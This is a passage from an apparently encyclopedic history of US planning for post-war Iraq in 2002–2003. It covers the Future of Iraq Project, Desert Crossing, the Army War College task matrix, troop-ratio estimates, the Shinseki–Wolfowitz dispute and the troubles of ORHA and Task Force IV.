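Some subjects got little attention from anyone. Hassen finds almost nothing on dealing with Iraq's neighbours beyond a few remarks on sharing river water with Turkey and Syria. The democratic principles group asked how the new state should relate to Islam but left Iraqis to decide later. The jurists noted that Saddam had told Sunni officers they would be the first targets of any change, and listed this among the main causes of possible violence. They proposed a plan to expose the dangers of sectarianism,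 which would have done little for officers who expected to lose their jobs.

A few proposals were odd. The free media group suggested taking every Iraqi journalist out of the country for a month of re-education, after which those who "get it" would return to work. Another group recommended a film about Puritan America to show Iraqis how theocracies fail. The economists were as hopeful about oil as the Pentagon was, and called oil policy "the most promising policy for the day after". Hassen notes that production was still poor three years after the invasion because of attacks, corruption and mismanagement.

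Fallows admits that he read the papers several months into the occupation, when it was "unfairly easy" to judge them. In 2,500 pages on almost every aspect of a country, some predictions are bound to come true, and later readers will remember those. But several groups independently raised disorder, jobless soldiers and electricity, so these were not obscure points that journalists dug out later. Fallows thought most of the project's judgements had held up well.

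### How the project lost its influence

The project met opposition before its first working group began work. State Department officials wanted a neutral private organisation to host it, and they held the April 2002 planning meeting at the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington. Senior officials elsewhere in the government objected, and by the end of the month State had decided to run the project itself.

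RAND gives two reasons for the objections. The institute's president had publicly criticised the administration's policy on the Arab-Israeli conflict, and some opposition politicians, who were not invited to most of the groups, feared that the project would reduce their influence. Ahmed Chalabi, the head of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile organisation, and the Pentagon's favoured candidate to lead Iraq, reportedly asked senior officials to block the institute in the hope that no other host would come forward. This account comes from one State Department official and from a book by David Phillips, who took part in the project, so it may be one-sided. The change of host mattered because the project might have passed for independent advice under a private institute, but every paper now came from the State Department.

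Being run by the State Department handicapped the Future of Iraq Project. Many officials at State wanted to tighten United Nations sanctions before threatening to overthrow Saddam. Cheney and Rumsfeld had reportedly concluded that diplomacy would not work, and Rumsfeld's staff worried throughout that any criticism from State was an attempt to stop the war. State Department officials told RAND that colleagues from their intelligence bureau were largely ignored in planning meetings, and that the Pentagon deliberately left them out of a war game in summer 2002.

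Fallows offers a more general explanation. Because the administration was choosing to go to war, it had to persuade Congress and the public that the war was worth fighting. Anyone who thought in detail about the aftermath would find costs and dangers that weakened the case for invading. So work on the aftermath came to look like opposition to the war, whatever the people doing it intended. Warrick was preparing for a war he was thought to oppose, and his most useful findings were the ones most likely to confirm his critics' suspicions.

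The State Department did not officially brief other departments on the project until October 2002. RAND attributes the delay to a fear that they would dismiss the project as another attempt to undermine support for the war. In the meantime, people outside the project knew little about it, and some did not know it existed. The delay was damaging because the NSC's committees on Iraq had been meeting since the summer, and Bush apparently decided that October to put the Pentagon in charge of post-war Iraq. The State Department prepared briefing slides dated 1 November, but in the copy that the National Security Archive obtained, the department had censored the sections on what it had learned and what this implied for Iraq. It is therefore hard to tell how plainly officials conveyed the exiles' warnings that autumn.

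State was partly to blame for its own weakness. Its bureaus disagreed with each other, and their representatives aired these disagreements at meetings with other departments. One former official told RAND that State never developed a single position. Officials from other departments were frustrated because they could not tell which view was State's. Powell's office does not seem to have resisted much. Greg Suchan, a senior official in the bureau that dealt with the military, recalled an instruction from the secretary's floor that the Pentagon was in charge and that State was to help but "not to rock the boat".

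The project still kept to a research schedule while the Pentagon was moving troops to Kuwait. On 24 December 2002 a State Department official asked the Environmental Protection Agency to lend experts to the water group for another three to six months. On that timetable, the group would still have been at work when the invasion began, and perhaps after Baghdad fell.

### Warrick's removal

Jay Garner, whom the Pentagon chose in January 2003 to lead ORHA, had to find out what the rest of the government had done. He heard about the Future of Iraq Project and brought Warrick onto his staff. Garner told Fallows that Rumsfeld then asked whether he had a man named Warrick on his team and told Garner to remove him. When Garner protested that Warrick was too valuable to lose, Rumsfeld replied that the order came "from such a high level that I can't overturn it".

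*Newsweek* concluded that the order had come from Cheney. *More on the firing*, a Talking Points Memo blog post, dates the conversation to March 2003. According to the post, Garner assured Warrick he would get him back and raised the matter with Rumsfeld again, but Rumsfeld said the decision came from above him. In Rieff's slightly different account, Garner asked for Warrick and his superiors refused. RAND, which interviewed ORHA's staff, agrees with Fallows that Warrick worked there briefly before he had to leave.

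Garner is the main source for this story, and he also said that Rumsfeld told him not to waste his time reading the project's papers. As Fallows observes, Garner had no intention of taking the blame for what went wrong in Baghdad, but other people describe the same hostility. Judith Yaphe, a former CIA analyst and historian of Iraq, said in Rieff's article that the Pentagon had "blacklisted" Warrick because he did not support its vision for the country, which she summed up as Chalabi. Istrabadi, who admired Wolfowitz and had no obvious reason to attack the Pentagon, said officials there saw the project's members as "part of 'them'".

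### Whether there was a plan to throw away

By the autumn of 2003, newspapers were describing the project as a State Department plan for rebuilding Iraq that the Pentagon had discarded. Feith rejects this in *Misconception 5*, another page on the website for his memoir, *War and Decision*. He argues that the project produced only "concept papers", which sometimes set out competing views without choosing between them. Iraqi exiles wrote the papers, not State Department officials. State sent them around the government, but Feith says that none of its officials presented them to the NSC or the committees beneath it as the department's proposal for post-war Iraq.

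He goes further and claims that the project's main recommendations were closer to his own office's views than to those of Powell and Powell's deputy, Richard Armitage. His example is the report on the transition to democracy, which Al Fadhal, Al Khafaji and colleagues (2003) published in shorter form as *Iraqi Opposition Report on the Transition to Democracy*. The claim has some merit, because the exiles' dislike of military government suited Feith, who wanted to hand over power quickly, better than it suited officials at State who expected a long occupation. Adopting the papers would therefore not simply have been a win for State.

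RAND and several others support Feith's view of the papers. RAND defines a plan as a set of steps in order of priority, ideally with somebody responsible for each, and finds nothing of the kind in the 13 volumes. It calls the press's description of them as a plan unwarranted, and doubts that Garner or Bremer could have absorbed so much material. David Kay, who led the search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, also said no task force could have picked the project up and carried it out. Paul Hughes, a retired colonel who worked for ORHA, thought the project had produced some useful background but had no chance of really influencing what happened after Saddam. It also wasn't ready, since its groups were still meeting in April 2003.

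Feith's denial of hostility is less convincing. He says that neither he nor, as far as he knew, the Pentagon's other leaders disliked the project, that he encouraged his staff to take part, and that they thought some of the work valuable. If so, it is odd that Rumsfeld passed on an order to dismiss the one man who knew all of it, even if the order came from higher up. A senior defence official told the *New York Times* in October 2003 that the project had been "mostly ignored". Feith's complaint that State failed to present the papers as policy is fair, but the department expected its warnings to be taken as sabotage and so had good reason to hesitate.

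RAND concluded that the project's ideas "could certainly have been used as the basis for a postwar plan", and that senior officials prevented this by sidelining it. That seems right. To act on the jurists' nine measures, somebody would have had to decide which buildings came first, estimate how many soldiers they needed, and give those soldiers orders. Officers could have begun this in the autumn of 2002, before the final reports, because the groups had been discussing the subjects since July. They could have done this work even if the exiles were wrong about some things.

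Officials did use some of the project's papers. The British inquiry into the war, in *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, mid-2001 to January 2003*, notes that the project ran separately from the official American planning process and did not contribute to it. But it quotes SIGIR's finding that the reports were the most rigorous assessment the US government made before the war, and that they informed operational planning "in some cases". After Baghdad fell, a senior CPA official called the study "our bible". ORHA's planners, who needed it earlier, were only slightly familiar with it, according to RAND.

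### What went with the people

Anyone in the government could have read the papers after Warrick left, but it would have been slow work without him. He knew which groups had done serious work and which had produced only six pages. He also knew the participants and could have told Garner whom to ask about a power station or a court. RAND thinks ORHA might well have based some of its plans on the project if he had stayed.

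According to Rieff, the Pentagon's planners took on none of the senior American officials who had worked on the project. Timothy Carney, a former ambassador who served under Garner, said that ORHA had scarcely any senior experts on the Arab world when it began. He recalled defence officials saying that such people were unwelcome because they did not believe Iraq could be democratic. Istrabadi disputed that State Department officials held this view. He said he had spent hundreds of hours with them, from Powell down, and had never heard one say that democracy was impossible in Iraq.

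The State Department had hoped that the project's meetings would prepare some of the Iraqi participants to serve in a new government, and several later did. Rend Rahim Francke, who had warned the Senate in August 2002 that Iraq would have no functioning police on the first day after the fighting, became the country's representative in Washington. RAND counts this as an indirect success for the project, though it came too late to help Garner.

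## Warnings and troop estimates before the war, 1999 to March 2003

CENTCOM had studied what might follow Saddam's rule before the exiles did. In 1998, after an American bombing campaign against Iraq, General Anthony Zinni, who headed the command until 2000, realised that he had a plan for defeating the Iraqi army but none for rebuilding the country. He organised a war game called Desert Crossing to find out what would happen if Saddam fell. The Hoover Institution dates it to 28–30 June 1999 and counts more than 70 participants, including people from the State Department, the Pentagon, the NSC and the CIA. The game was a seminar in which CENTCOM presented a draft plan and the participants discussed its risks in a "most likely" and a "worst case" scenario.

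*Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother, 2006), an introduction to the declassified papers, summarises their conclusions. Rival groups might fight for power, the country might split along religious and ethnic lines, and its neighbours might turn hostile. Some participants thought a transitional government would face a "period of widespread bloodshed". They considered democracy unattainable but thought a government representing several groups might be possible. They also doubted that secure borders and public order would be enough if Iraqis saw their new rulers as weak or as servants of a foreign power.

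Zinni's plan called for 400,000 troops, 240,000 more than Rumsfeld later approved. He wanted to "flood the towns and villages" immediately because he expected security to be the first problem. Thomas Blanton, whose archive obtained the papers, concluded in CBS News' *War Games In '99 Predicted Iraq Problems* that even 400,000 troops would have left a failed state. A three-day seminar can't support that conclusion, because it could record what officials feared but not test how many soldiers would have prevented it.

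Zinni says that he asked the State Department and other civilian agencies to take on parts of a reconstruction plan, and that none was interested. When war looked likely, he called CENTCOM, his former command, and told it to revisit Desert Crossing. The person who answered said, "What's that? Never heard of it." Victor Renuart, an Air Force general, gives a different account, in which CENTCOM's planners considered the game's conclusions and rejected them because they called for three armoured divisions and the planners wanted one. Zinni had publicly opposed the war by October 2002, so he had a reason to stress the neglect, but the 1999 papers confirm that the warnings existed. The two accounts are compatible, since whoever answered the phone may not have known what senior planners had rejected.

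### Aid agencies and the State Department memo

In the months before the war, think tanks and academic organisations sponsored several analyses of what Iraq would need, which RAND says they intended to influence the government's planning. *Reconstructing Iraq* (Crane and Terrill, 2003), a study for the US Army War College, reports that aid organisations warned at two Washington conferences in October and November 2002 that years of sanctions had left few charities or international agencies in a position to enter Iraq. They said that none could work where chemical or biological weapons had been used, and that most would avoid places where their use was even rumoured. The war's stated purpose was to find such weapons, yet CENTCOM was counting on civilians to take over soon after the fighting.

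On 7 February 2003, the heads of three State Department bureaux wrote to Paula Dobriansky, the under secretary for democracy and global affairs, about "serious planning gaps for post-conflict public security and humanitarian assistance". Their bureaux handled human rights, international law enforcement and refugees, according to a news agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In the memo, which the National Security Archive published in 2005, they noted CENTCOM's "reluctance to take on 'policing' roles" and warned that neglecting public security in the short term could lead to serious human rights abuses and undermine an otherwise successful campaign.

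The three officials added that they had already raised these issues with top CENTCOM officials. So at least six weeks before the invasion, CENTCOM's leaders knew that the civilians they expected to rely on were worried about who would police Iraq. But the three officials sent the memo itself to a colleague who had no say over troops, 18 days after Bush had made the Pentagon responsible for the aftermath.

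### The Army War College's list of tasks

Crane and Terrill's study began in October 2002, when the War College's Strategic Studies Institute and the Army's operations staff set up a team to work out what soldiers would have to do after a victory in Iraq. The team presented its first findings in December at a workshop with officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and the Joint Staff. The Army published the study in February 2003.

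The study begins with past occupations. Allied staffs spent two years planning the occupation of Germany before it surrendered in 1945, and within three months of the surrender the troops had disarmed the German forces and reopened police stations and courts. Panama in 1989 was closer to what would happen in Baghdad. American forces quickly overthrew its ruler, Manuel Noriega, but their plan assigned a single battalion of military police to guard a detention centre, all the convoys and many important buildings, and to be ready to restore law and order as well. Looting spread across the country. Before the intervention in Haiti in 1994, government departments had agreed on a checklist of who would restore each essential service. According to an endnote, the researchers got a draft of this checklist from Colonel Michael Fitzgerald of CENTCOM's planning staff, so the command had a model for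 a joint civilian and military plan in its own files.

Crane and Terrill judge the planning for Kuwait in 1991 much more harshly than SIGIR does. They found that neither the Army nor the Pentagon had an adequate plan for rebuilding the country, and that civilian agencies were even less prepared. Army engineers, Kuwaiti volunteers and the Saudi government made up for the poor planning by improvising. If Crane and Terrill are right, Kuwait is weaker evidence than it first appears that the Pentagon could plan for the aftermath of a war while fighting it.

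The heart of the study is a matrix of 135 tasks in 21 categories, from security and courts to fisheries. It rates each task by its importance to the military commander:

- 35 are critical, meaning that the commander risks failure unless he gives them immediate attention and resources.
- 32 are essential. They also need quick attention but are generally less urgent.
- 68 are important, which means that they matter more in later phases or belong mainly to civilians.

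The matrix also shows who should do each task in each of four phases: Security, Stabilize, Build Institutions and Handover/Redeploy. Coalition forces would do nearly everything in the Security phase, which the researchers expected to last three or four months, and about three-quarters of the work in the next six months. These are some of the entries:

| Task | Rating | Who does it in the Security phase | Who does it in the Stabilize phase |
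|---|---|---|---|
| Establish and run police | Critical | Coalition forces | Justice and State Departments, coalition forces, Arab Police Academy |
| Disarm groups and secure weapons | Critical | Coalition forces | Coalition forces |
| Restore electricity | Critical | Coalition forces | USAID, Energy Department |
| Repair roads and streets | Critical | Coalition forces | USAID, coalition forces, Future of Iraq Project |
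| Protect historical artefacts | Important | Coalition forces, Iraqis | State and Justice Departments, USAID, Iraqis |

In the Security phase, the matrix assigns nearly three-quarters of the tasks to the military, about 70 to the military alone and another 28 shared with others. The Pentagon regarded most of Phase IV as civilian work. Crane and Terrill also wanted civilians to take over as early as possible, but they warned planners not to count on much civilian help at the start.

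The matrix assigns roads, ports and courts to the Future of Iraq Project, a set of discussion groups that could not have carried out such work. It also gives no number of soldiers for any task. The researchers said that the force would need many more military police, engineers, transport units and civil affairs troops (soldiers who deal with local government and civilians), and urged the Army to work out the numbers in more detail. With a month left before the war, there was little time to do so, and even less to call up reservists.

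Their political advice was at least as good as the matrix. They saw a serious risk of the United States "winning the war and losing the peace". They argued against breaking up the regular Iraqi army, because it was one of the few institutions that stood for national unity and because discharged soldiers might join militias. They expected Iraqis to welcome the Americans at first and then lose patience. A few attackers could speed this up by provoking searches and mass arrests that turned neutral people against the occupation, as had happened to Israel in Lebanon. They also warned that leaving early could bring civil war.

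### Soldiers per thousand people

An army keeping order has to guard people rather than fight an enemy, so planners often estimate its size from the population, usually as the number of soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants. RAND compared this ratio at the start of several operations, taking most of the figures from a 2003 study of nation-building by James Dobbins and colleagues. Applying the ratios to Iraq's roughly 25 million people gives very different troop numbers.

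| Operation | Soldiers per 1,000 people | Force for 25 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 20.0 | 500,000 |
| Bosnia | 18.6 | 465,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 6.6 | 165,000 |
| Somalia | 5.0 | 125,000 |
| Haiti | 3.5 | 87,500 |

The 2003 study calculated that matching Kosovo's ratio of 20 troops per 1,000 residents would take 526,000 troops in Iraq, which implies a population of about 26 million. The shortage was worse in Baghdad than in the country as a whole. RAND estimates that the units there could provide no more than 15,000 soldiers for security duties in a city of 6.2 million, or 2.4 per 1,000. Kosovo's ratio would have required 124,000 in Baghdad alone, equal to three-quarters of the entire force in Iraq.

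These ratios are only a rule of thumb. They show how many soldiers an operation had, not how many it needed, and a planner can get almost any answer by choosing the precedent. Crane and Terrill put the occupation force in Japan at more than 500,000 in 1945. Japan had about 72 million people, so the ratio was roughly 7 per 1,000, close to Iraq's in 2003. Yet Japan stayed peaceful. Its emperor had told his people to accept defeat, and its government was still working.

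The ratios also depend on who is counted. RAND's figure for Afghanistan is 0.46 if it includes the American troops still fighting there, but 0.18 if it counts only the international peacekeepers. The figure for Baghdad covers only soldiers available for security, so it is not strictly comparable with ratios based on a whole force. The ratios also do not separate military police from tank crews, though the Panama case suggests that the difference matters a great deal. Still, Baghdad's 2.4 per 1,000 is below even Haiti's level, and the city's police had gone home, so it is hard to call the ratio adequate however the troops are counted.

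### Shinseki and Wolfowitz

The argument about numbers became public on 25 February 2003, when General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee. Senator Carl Levin asked him how large an occupation force Iraq would need. According to Giggenheim's Associated Press report, *Occupying force in Iraq could be in hundreds of thousands*, Shinseki said he could not give a specific figure and would rely on the commanders in the region, but he offered an order of magnitude, "several hundred thousand soldiers". In remarks quoted by Dawn, he explained that Iraq was a large country with "the kinds of ethnic tensions that could lead to other problems". He added that it took a significant ground force to keep people safe and fed.

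According to RAND, Shinseki based his estimate on his service in the Balkans and on several studies by and for the Army. In late February he also asked Task Force IV, a new military planning staff for the aftermath, which told him that Iraq would need 300,000 to 500,000 troops, depending on conditions at the start. His own staff had reached similar figures. Other Army generals shared his main concern, but RAND found none who said so publicly before the war.

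Two days later, Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, replied at a hearing on the defence budget, calling the idea of several hundred thousand American troops "wildly off the mark" (House Budget Committee, 2003). He said it was hard to conceive that keeping Iraq stable would take more forces than fighting the war and securing the surrender of Saddam's army. But a fast armoured column can defeat an army without holding most of the country, whereas an occupier needs troops in every town at once. The Balkan operations had needed large forces for that reason, even though nobody was fighting a major war when the troops arrived.

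Wolfowitz answered the Balkan comparison by saying that Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting each other as they had in Bosnia, because Saddam's regime had killed people of every group. He added that northern Iraq had been free of Saddam since 1991 and had stayed "reasonably stable" without any American ground troops. This was his best evidence, since it came from Iraq itself, but it left out the war between the two main Kurdish parties in the mid-1990s. Crane and Terrill describe how the parties, both with their own militias, killed thousands of people. One had help from Iran, and the other invited Saddam's army back in. The north also already had Kurdish authorities, while the rest of Iraq would have nothing similar once the regime had gone.

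He also expected others to share the work. He said that several countries had privately offered to help with reconstruction and that even France would have a strong interest in it. Iraqis could supply much of the manpower, including army units purged of their Ba'athist leaders. CENTCOM was making the same assumption about the Iraqi army, and if it proved wrong, the Americans would need the larger force.

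Last, Wolfowitz argued that nobody could know the number, because the administration could not predict whether Saddam would use chemical weapons or wreck the oil fields, or how Iraqis would receive the troops. After meeting Iraqi-Americans in Detroit, however, he was "reasonably certain" that Iraqis would greet the troops as liberators. He also argued that publishing a number would be risky while the United States was still assembling a coalition and seeking a peaceful solution at the United Nations, and that Iraqis might read a high figure as a plan for occupation and a low one as a sign that the Americans would abandon them.

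Diplomacy was a fair reason to keep an estimate secret, but RAND found that Rumsfeld's office had never systematically made one. If the range of outcomes was as wide as Wolfowitz said, he had little basis for being certain that Shinseki was wrong, and the prudent course was to have more troops ready than the best guess required. Shinseki's figure of several hundred thousand was also not unusual inside the Pentagon. Franks had told Bush to expect perhaps 250,000 troops, which is closer to Shinseki's estimate than Wolfowitz's phrase "wildly off the mark" suggests.

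Congress had no way to settle the dispute over troop numbers. *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* (Schmitt, 2003), in the *New York Times*, reported that Wolfowitz also declined to say what the war would cost, and that House Democrats accused him of hiding the administration's internal estimates. Rumsfeld, who had also dismissed Shinseki's estimate, conceded in a 2006 briefing that it "turns out he was right". But he blamed commanders for not requesting more troops, and said that "there is no damned guidebook" for the number. AlterNet, which published the remarks in *Rumsfeld blames the generals for poor pre war planning* (2008), objected that he had resisted generals who did ask for more.

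### What the forecasts got wrong

Most people know of these warnings because someone looked for them after the occupation had gone badly. Freedom of information requests made the State Department memo public in 2005 and the Desert Crossing papers public in 2006. People file fewer requests for forecasts that proved wrong, so a fair assessment of these warnings would also check what else the same people predicted.

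Crane and Terrill made so many predictions that their paper is the best test of how accurate the prewar warnings were. They cited initial projections of around 100,000 troops for the occupation, based on studies of Germany, Japan and other cases, though they called all such figures highly speculative. That is about 4 troops per 1,000 Iraqis, and Wolfowitz could have cited it against Shinseki's higher estimate. They rated preparing for oil fires as a critical task, but Saddam's forces set few wells alight. They thought that the war might displace millions of people in the worst case and that medical crises were extremely likely. The State Department's memo was also as worried about humanitarian aid as about public order. The humanitarian crisis did not happen. But Crane and Terrill gave the protection of artefacts their lowest rating, a few weeks before looters entered the National Museum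 in Baghdad.

The study was partly right about the insurgency. It described guerrilla attacks, suicide bombings and the cycle of reprisals with some accuracy. But it judged a mass uprising unlikely for at least the first year, because gratitude and uncertainty would restrain people, and it associated the danger of violence with a long stay. Organised attacks on American troops began within months. The study also singled out Shi'a militants as especially dangerous, by analogy with Lebanon, whereas the early insurgency came mainly from Sunni Arabs. It said that Sunnis had every reason to fear losing power under democracy, but treated this mostly as an obstacle to political reform.

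Shinseki warned of ethnic tensions and State Department officials warned of human rights abuses, but neither described an organised insurgency against the occupiers. Desert Crossing came closer because it included rival factions, though its participants were thinking of Iraqis killing each other. Even a government that believed all these forecasts would have been surprised by the enemy it faced in the autumn of 2003.

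Anyone who had heeded the prewar warnings would have been much less surprised by the events of April 2003. Zinni, the three bureau heads, the War College team and Shinseki all said, for different reasons, that keeping order would be an immediate job and that soldiers would have to do much of it. The exiles had said so too, and CFLCC's own planners reached a similar view in early 2003. But RAND found that nobody in the military planned for the possibility that there would be no Iraqi police.

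## Late attempts to plan the aftermath, December 2002 to April 2003

From 8 to 17 December 2002, CENTCOM rehearsed the invasion in a war game called Internal Look. RAND reports that the staff spent nearly all of it on Phases I to III. At the end they discussed Phase IV in general terms and agreed that the State Department would do most of the work. Gary Luck, a retired general advising them, asked what the military's role would be. Nobody had an answer ready, and Luck told them they needed a planning staff to find one.

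In the three months before the invasion, four groups worked on plans for the aftermath: a new military task force, the Pentagon's office under Garner, CFLCC's planners in Kuwait, and an older group planning humanitarian relief. Only the relief planners affected how the war was fought.

### A task force that nobody owned

Lieutenant General Casey of the Joint Staff took up Luck's suggestion, though SIGIR says he acted after hearing from Major Thomas Fisher, one of the two majors assigned to Phase IV. Fisher had started an intense planning session on 11 December with 40 people from several departments, and he briefed the Joint Staff three days later. "We were anticipating chaos", he recalled. Luck's suggestion and Fisher's briefing came in the same fortnight, so both probably influenced Casey. Casey ordered the armed services to supply 58 people for a new staff, Task Force IV, which he hoped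 would grow into the military headquarters for post-war Iraq.

CENTCOM had asked for a corps commander, a three-star general, with a staff that had already worked together. It got Brigadier General Steven Hawkins, a one-star engineer who had served under Casey in Bosnia, and a staff of strangers. Few of them had worked with the other services, and their political adviser was an expert on China. When they reached Tampa in January, workmen were still wiring their offices. Hawkins told SIGIR that he took his first pads of paper from the display tables at a trade show in the Officers' Club. Colonel Fitzgerald of CENTCOM called the new arrivals "orphan children", but some of his colleagues saw them as an attempt by the Joint Staff to interfere.

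Nobody sent the task force formal guidance, so its members took their objectives from Feith's Senate testimony of 11 February. They divided Iraq into seven military sectors and calculated that the post-war force would need at least 90 battalions or their equivalent, which meant at least about 200,000 American personnel once headquarters, hospitals and other support were included. On 21 February they gave CFLCC a list of ten questions that only Washington could answer, including which laws would apply, which currency would be legal tender, who would vet officials, and what to do with Iraq's prisoners. RAND found that the task force never received a reply.

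By then the task force was in Kuwait. Hawkins had moved it there at the end of January, after only two weeks in Tampa, and for almost two weeks some members of the Joint Staff did not know where it was. The move put it beside CFLCC's planners, who had been working on Phase IV for months. Most of them had never heard of the task force. Hawkins believed he was now in charge of all Phase IV planning, but CFLCC's planners thought he would take over only after they had gone home. The two staffs therefore planned the same mission separately, and the task force did not see the war plan until late February.

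McKiernan, who outranked Hawkins by two stars, placed the task force under his British deputy, Major General Albert Whitley, and disbanded it in the last week of March. About half its members went to ORHA, which based much of its campaign plan on their work. Some of the others took their hard drives with them, and no office kept the rest of the files.

The job of running the post-war headquarters went instead to V Corps, the army formation that was about to fight its way to Baghdad. Its staff had to become a headquarters for the whole country while still fighting. *ON POINT II*, an Army history of the period, concludes that V Corps lacked the extra people this required when it took over on 15 June.

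### ORHA and its empty offices

In October, Bush had apparently chosen the Pentagon to lead the post-war effort, but Rumsfeld's first order to set up an office lasted only a few days. SIGIR dates the revival to 18 December, when Bush told the NSC that war was inevitable. He signed the directive, NSPD-24, on 20 January 2003. The White House's *NSPD 36*, which replaced it in 2004, confirms the date. Powell did not object. He told SIGIR that the State Department lacked the people to deal with the immediate aftermath of a war eight thousand miles away. Rumsfeld also had a good argument that a single chain of command would prevent soldiers and civilians in Iraq from answering to separate authorities, as they had in Bosnia and Kosovo.

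But the directive also ended the existing arrangements. Abrams and Cleveland had led the NSC's working group on relief and reconstruction since the summer. According to Natsios, the head of USAID, they lost that role within a day. Frank Miller of the NSC staff remembered two defence officials telling him to "stay out, we don't need your help". Departments that had been planning for months now had to pass their work to an office with no desks or telephones.

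Feith had telephoned Garner on 9 January. Garner was a sensible choice, since he had led the operation that protected and fed the Kurds of northern Iraq in 1991. According to RAND, Feith told him to coordinate other departments' plans and not to write new ones. Feith later described the job to Congress, in testimony quoted by The Foreign Service Journal, as "integrating the work" of relief, reconstruction and civil administration. But according to an official statement reproduced in SourceWatch's *Office of Reconstruction and Humanitarian Assistance*, ORHA was to develop "the detailed plans" that CENTCOM's commander would use to administer Iraq. These were very different jobs, and eight weeks was a short time for either. Garner found no master plan to coordinate and nobody ready to brief him. He learned by word of mouth what other offices had done, and heard of Feith's own Office of Special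 Plans only when an aide came across it just before the invasion.

Garner also had trouble finding staff. Rice's staff told the departments to lend him experts, but few did, and RAND thinks many were wary of putting their staff under a new Pentagon office. Casey refused his request for 90 military staff until Garner arranged to complain to Rumsfeld. Garner wanted at least 300 people before he left for the region. When ORHA flew to Kuwait on 16 March, it had 151 by RAND's count and 167 by SIGIR's. Only about a dozen of those on the plane knew any Arabic.

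Rumsfeld made this worse. He had already ordered Garner to drop Warrick, and on the day before the flight he said he wanted to replace the officials Garner had chosen to supervise Iraq's ministries. Garner decided to ignore the replacements unless they turned up. Garner had also given Rumsfeld four options for rebuilding Iraq, from the bare minimum to the whole country, and said the work would cost billions. Rumsfeld told him he was "sadly mistaken" if he thought the United States would spend even one billion, but Congress provided nearly $50 billion over the next five years.

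### The February meeting

On 21 and 22 February, Garner gathered several hundred people at the National Defense University in Washington to go through ORHA's plans. It was the first meeting of all the military and civilian organisations with a role in the aftermath.

They spent much of the time on Iraq's ministries, of which ORHA had counted 23. ORHA planned a team for each, with three parts:

- a senior American or allied official, who would guide the ministry and could veto its decisions
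- Iraqi exiles with technical knowledge
- the "last Iraqi standing", meaning the most senior official left once the leading Ba'athists had gone.

The idea was that a few people at the top of each ministry could leave and the civil servants would carry on under new leaders. This was a reasonable way to run a centralised state with a small staff, but American intelligence knew so little about the Iraqi government that ORHA later discovered ministries in Baghdad that nobody had told it about, including one for youth. And 17 of the 23 ministries had only a temporary adviser at the time of the meeting.

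The scheme also required the ministries to survive the war, so somebody had to guard them. CENTCOM's representatives said the military would remove Saddam and defeat his forces but would not provide security afterwards. When George Ward, the ambassador in charge of ORHA's relief work, asked how he should protect food convoys, an officer told him to "hire war lords". Ward realised that the officer was thinking of Afghanistan, because Iraq had no warlords. Dick Mayer, a former policeman from the Justice Department, proposed sending 5,000 international police advisers, but nobody planned to send them.

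The official notes of the meeting, which SIGIR quotes, describe the planned force as "inadequate for the first step of securing all the major urban areas" and warn of chaos that could defeat the whole strategy. A month before the invasion, everyone who would have to work in post-war Iraq had been told that nobody was going to police it, but the people at the meeting could not change that. CENTCOM's officers had come with instructions limiting how far they could cooperate, and Franks's deputy, General John Abizaid, whom Garner expected to command in Iraq, was not there. ORHA later prepared a briefing, known as "cop on the beat", to show that troops would have to keep order if the Iraqi police could not. It reached at least the committee of deputy heads. The reply was always that the military would not do this, and nobody named anyone else who would.

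Bush may have thought law and order was settled. Miller recalled that Bush and Rice asked Franks whether it was covered, and that Franks said it was, because every village would have a mayor and a structure of officers. Asked if he was sure, Franks repeated, "It's covered". If Miller remembered this correctly, Bush asked the right question, but CENTCOM's own delegates had contradicted Franks's answer, or soon would.

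Garner raised some of the meeting's concerns with Bush on 10 March. He asked for money to pay Iraq's civil servants, police and soldiers, and for international forces to help keep order. He also proposed putting Iraqi soldiers to work on reconstruction, which Bush approved. The same day, Miller recommended that only senior Ba'athists should lose their posts. The NSC staff estimated their number at about 25,000, just over 1 per cent of the government's payroll. Two days later Feith told Bush that the Iraqi army would be kept, and that the coalition would share power with an interim Iraqi authority soon after Saddam fell. These decisions were sensible, but they came in the last ten days before the war, and all depended on the Iraqi state still functioning when the Americans arrived.

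### Basra or Baghdad

Garner had planned to begin in Basra, the main city of the south, as soon as coalition troops secured it, and he had briefed senior officers and officials on this for several weeks. In the second week of March, McKiernan told him by video link that most of the troops would go straight to Baghdad and that he should not expect to enter Basra. Nobody had told Garner that the Phase IV plan had ORHA arriving in Baghdad after 120 days, when most of the country was expected to be calm. RAND believes that he could have prepared a different plan if he had known the main features of the invasion from the start. There was no obvious security reason to withhold them from the man who was going to administer the country.

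Nobody in Kuwait was expecting ORHA. McKiernan did not want a mostly civilian organisation inside his headquarters at Camp Doha, so it moved into the Hilton hotel, 45 minutes away. The hotel had no secure link to the military's networks, so ORHA's staff could not receive classified plans or discuss them by telephone. They bought phone cards in the gift shop and used their personal email accounts. When they asked for vehicles, guards and communications, CFLCC replied that the war needed them all. This was true, but it meant that preparation for the aftermath stopped whenever it needed the same resources as combat.

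Garner tried to repair the divided command by asking Rumsfeld to put Abizaid in charge of Iraq, with Garner and McKiernan as equals under him. Rumsfeld refused, and hung up when Garner phoned from Kuwait to try again. Powell told SIGIR that he warned Bush and Rice that they had created two chains of command, one military and one under Garner. They denied it, then checked and found that he was right. NSPD-24 had therefore created the split that Rumsfeld wanted it to prevent.

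On 27 and 28 March, a week into the war, Garner brought the planning staffs together at the Hilton. They removed some conflicts between their plans but did not agree on a common plan. When Baghdad fell twelve days later, ORHA was still at the hotel because McKiernan had no troops available to protect its staff. Garner flew to Qatar on 17 April to ask Franks to let him into Baghdad, and arrived there four days later.

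### The red team's finding

CFLCC's planners had most of what Hawkins and Garner lacked. They knew the war plan, had a trained staff, and worked for the general who would carry it out. Colonel Kevin Benson, interviewed in the Combat Studies Institute's *Operational Leadership Experiences in the Global War on Terrorism* (2006), headed them from June 2002. After finishing Cobra II, the plan for the ground war, they began to test it. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Peterson, who led intelligence planning, ran a red team, a group assigned to find a plan's weaknesses.

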